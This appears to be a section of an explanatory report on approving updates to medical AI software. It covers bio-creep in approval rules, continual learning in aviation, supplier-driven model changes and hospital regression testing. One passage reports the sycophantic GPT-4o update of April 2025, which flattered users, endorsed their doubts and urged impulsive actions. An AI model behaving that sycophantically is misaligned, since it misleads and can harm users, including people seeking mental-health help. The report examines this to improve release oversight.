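Suppose a plan accepts any update whose sensitivity is no more than one percentage point below that of the version it replaces. If the first version finds 90% of patients with the disease and each update lowers that by one point, every update passes, but after ten updates the program finds only 80%. It then misses 200 of every 1,000 patients with the disease, up from 100 with the first version.

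If each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last, drugs can gradually get worse, which drug researchers call *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, argue that the risk is greater for software, because a company can produce a new version far more quickly than a new drug. This can happen even if the company intends no harm, since it may want a cheaper program that uses fewer measurements, or may repeatedly fit its training data too closely.

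Feng and colleagues simulated a developer who proposes a series of updates, and compared several rules for approving them. An update had to be better on either sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) and no more than five points worse on the other. In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. Each update is acceptable on its own, but two in a row leave both measures 1.25 points lower.

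The table gives sensitivity, averaged over 50 runs. Specificity followed the same pattern.

| Rule for approving an update | Steady decline: last version | Improvement, then ups and downs: last version | Model retrained on growing data: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
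| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first simulation, comparing each update with the last approved version produced bio-creep. The rule approved about nine of the declining updates, and sensitivity fell by seven points. Comparing each update with the first version instead prevented nearly all of that loss.

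But a fixed reference can become too easy to beat. In the second simulation, the program improved a great deal before its performance began to fluctuate. The rule still compared each update with the first version, so it approved about 40 more updates, many of them worse than the program they replaced.

Comparing each update with every approved version avoids both problems. Suppose a program starts at 90% and improves to 95%, with a margin of one point. A rule based only on the first version would let it fall to 89%, and one based only on the latest version would let it lose up to a point with every update, indefinitely. If an update can be no more than one point below any approved version, the program can't go below 94%.

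That limit applies to true performance, which tests only estimate. If a developer submits 100 bad updates and each has a 5% chance of passing, about five will pass. Feng and colleagues therefore give the rule an error budget. Each new proposal uses some of it, which makes the tests stricter, and the budget recovers as old proposals drop out of a moving window. In their simulations, the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 periods could not exceed 0.2. With an unlimited window, the budget would run out and hardly anything could pass. They suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

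The guarantee assumes that patients and data stay the same. In another simulation, the versions' performance rose and fell at different times, so a bad update could look good on the day of the test. The cautious rule ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for a program that was never updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) presents approval rules for shifting data. The problem matters in practice because such shifts are a common reason for updating a model.

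American law has one fixed reference of this kind. Makers often win clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has changed under a plan, the new one must match the version that existed before those changes, so a competitor can't use a program whose performance has gradually declined as its standard.

### Learning in service

Aviation regulators have been more cautious than the FDA about systems that keep learning in use. EASA's 2024 guidance covers models that finish learning before approval and are then frozen. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety similarly distinguishes "learned" systems, which are fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which can change in service.

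Suppose 100 aircraft with the same software complete three million flights without a failure. By the rule of three, this supports a claim of less than one failure in a million flights. If each aircraft has been learning from its own flights, there are 100 different systems with 30,000 flights each, which supports a claim of only less than one failure in 10,000 flights. Even that claim is too strong, because each system also changed during its flights.

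A system's success can also distort the data it learns from. On the hospital ward, warnings that led staff to prevent an emergency looked like false alarms in the records. A system that kept learning from those records would underestimate the risk to the patients it warns about, and would stop warning about them.

A developer can get much of the benefit of continual learning without these problems by keeping the model in service frozen while a copy learns in the background. The developer tests the copy and releases it on a known date, so each release is an ordinary update that a change plan can cover. The system adapts in weeks instead of hours, but that seems acceptable for most diagnosis and driving. A system that must adjust to one patient may need to adapt faster, and could instead have fixed limits on how far it may adjust.

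### When the supplier changes the model

In the cases discussed so far, the system's maker decides when to change it. But a hospital may use a product built on a general-purpose model, which another company trained for many uses and updates on its own schedule. The product's answers can then change even when the hospital's software and procedures stay the same.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised this behaviour as a safety concern for people seeking help with their mental health.

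The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update then went through a substantial review:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
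| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| A release test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, but none of that work had become part of its release process. The measurements were good but a few experts were uneasy, and OpenAI chose to rely on the measurements. It later called this the wrong decision.

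People often like being agreed with, so sycophancy could have raised the scores in the trial with users. More users would have made the result more precise but no more informative about this fault. The experts' doubts were the only sign of it, and under the process, those doubts could not stop the release.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected users to find the change subtle. Afterwards it promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the evidence is qualitative, and to announce even subtle changes.

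OpenAI responded quickly and gave an unusually frank public explanation, but it was judging the model for ChatGPT's users. A company that sells a model for thousands of purposes can't test it for each one, so a hospital can't use the supplier's tests in place of its own.

Regulators have only begun to address this question. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive reported afterwards that no device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way. Many such products would depend on another company's model, which that company might update after the device's release (National Law Review, *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*). Device makers may need to monitor that model as well as their own product (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*,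 2026).

The paper also raises the idea of a master file, which a model's supplier would submit to the FDA for device makers to rely on. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to show their own products are safe and effective. That duty would fall to the company that knows how the model will be used, but the company can't fulfil it if the supplier changes the model without warning. The paper sets no requirements, and the comment period closed on 19 October.

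### What a hospital or operator can do

The first protection is a contract that keeps the product on the same model version until the hospital chooses to change it. Such a contract would have protected a hospital from a fault like GPT-4o's, provided the supplier kept the old version running. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so the contract should also specify how long each will remain available and how much notice the hospital will get. It should also require notice of changes to the model's standing instructions and filters, which can alter its answers even when the model is the same.

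During the notice period the hospital can run its own regression test, a fixed set of cases that every new version must handle at least as well as the old one. The set should include past failures, ordinary cases that the old version got right, and cases for each important claim in the safety case. Suppose it contains 400 questions in which a patient states a mistaken belief, such as "chest pain is nothing to worry about". The old version agrees with the patient in 20 of them and the new one in 40. If the two versions were equally likely to agree, a difference that large would arise less than 1% of the time.

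Generative models can answer the same question differently each time, so asking once isn't enough to test them. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question one time in ten, a single run won't show it 90% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Like OpenAI's review, a regression test covers only the faults that somebody thought of. The hospital can partly fill this gap by running the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks, without showing its answers to staff, and having clinicians read the cases where the two differ. Those clinicians need the authority to delay the change. The hospital should also record which version produced each answer, so that an investigator can tell whether a run of errors began with an update.

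Finally, the hospital needs to be able to restore the old version. Staff should practise doing this and check that that version still works with any other software that has changed since. A small clinic may not have the bargaining power or the staff for all this. It could share a test set with other clinics, or buy from a device maker that takes on these duties under its change plan.

### The cost of waiting

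All these checks take time, and patients can be harmed while a better version awaits approval. In Feng and colleagues' simulation of a model that learned from growing data, approving every update immediately gave an average sensitivity of 92.2%, which means 78 missed patients in every 1,000 with the disease. The most cautious rule gave 82.5%, or 175 missed patients, and without any updates the model would have missed 426. The simulation favours fast approval because more data nearly always improved the model, but it shows that leaving a system unchanged is not always the safe choice.

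Whether a hospital should delay an update for more testing depends on how quickly it would notice a bad one. Suppose its diagnostic program misses 40 patients a year. A good update would cut that to 30, and a bad one would raise it to 80. An extra month of testing would catch the bad update, but if the update is good, the program would miss about 0.8 more patients during the delay.

| Time to notice and reverse a bad update | Extra patients missed if it is bad | The month of testing is worthwhile if the chance of a bad update exceeds |
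|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.8 | 52% |
| Three months | 10 | 8% |
| One year | 40 | 2% |

A hospital has good reason to update quickly if it learns within days whether the system's outputs were correct and can restore the previous version overnight, but it should test for longer if it learns of mistakes a year later. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA has asked whether to accept more uncertainty before releasing generative AI devices in return for more monitoring afterwards. By the same reasoning, this trade makes sense only if the monitoring detects harm quickly and somebody can act on it.

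The calculation is less suitable for a fleet of cars, where a bad update could kill someone before monitoring detected the problem. A company can limit that danger by releasing the update to a few vehicles first. When an update repairs a known hazard, the company can also restrict operation until it has tested the repair, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways. This protects people in the meantime, so the company has less reason to rush the tests.
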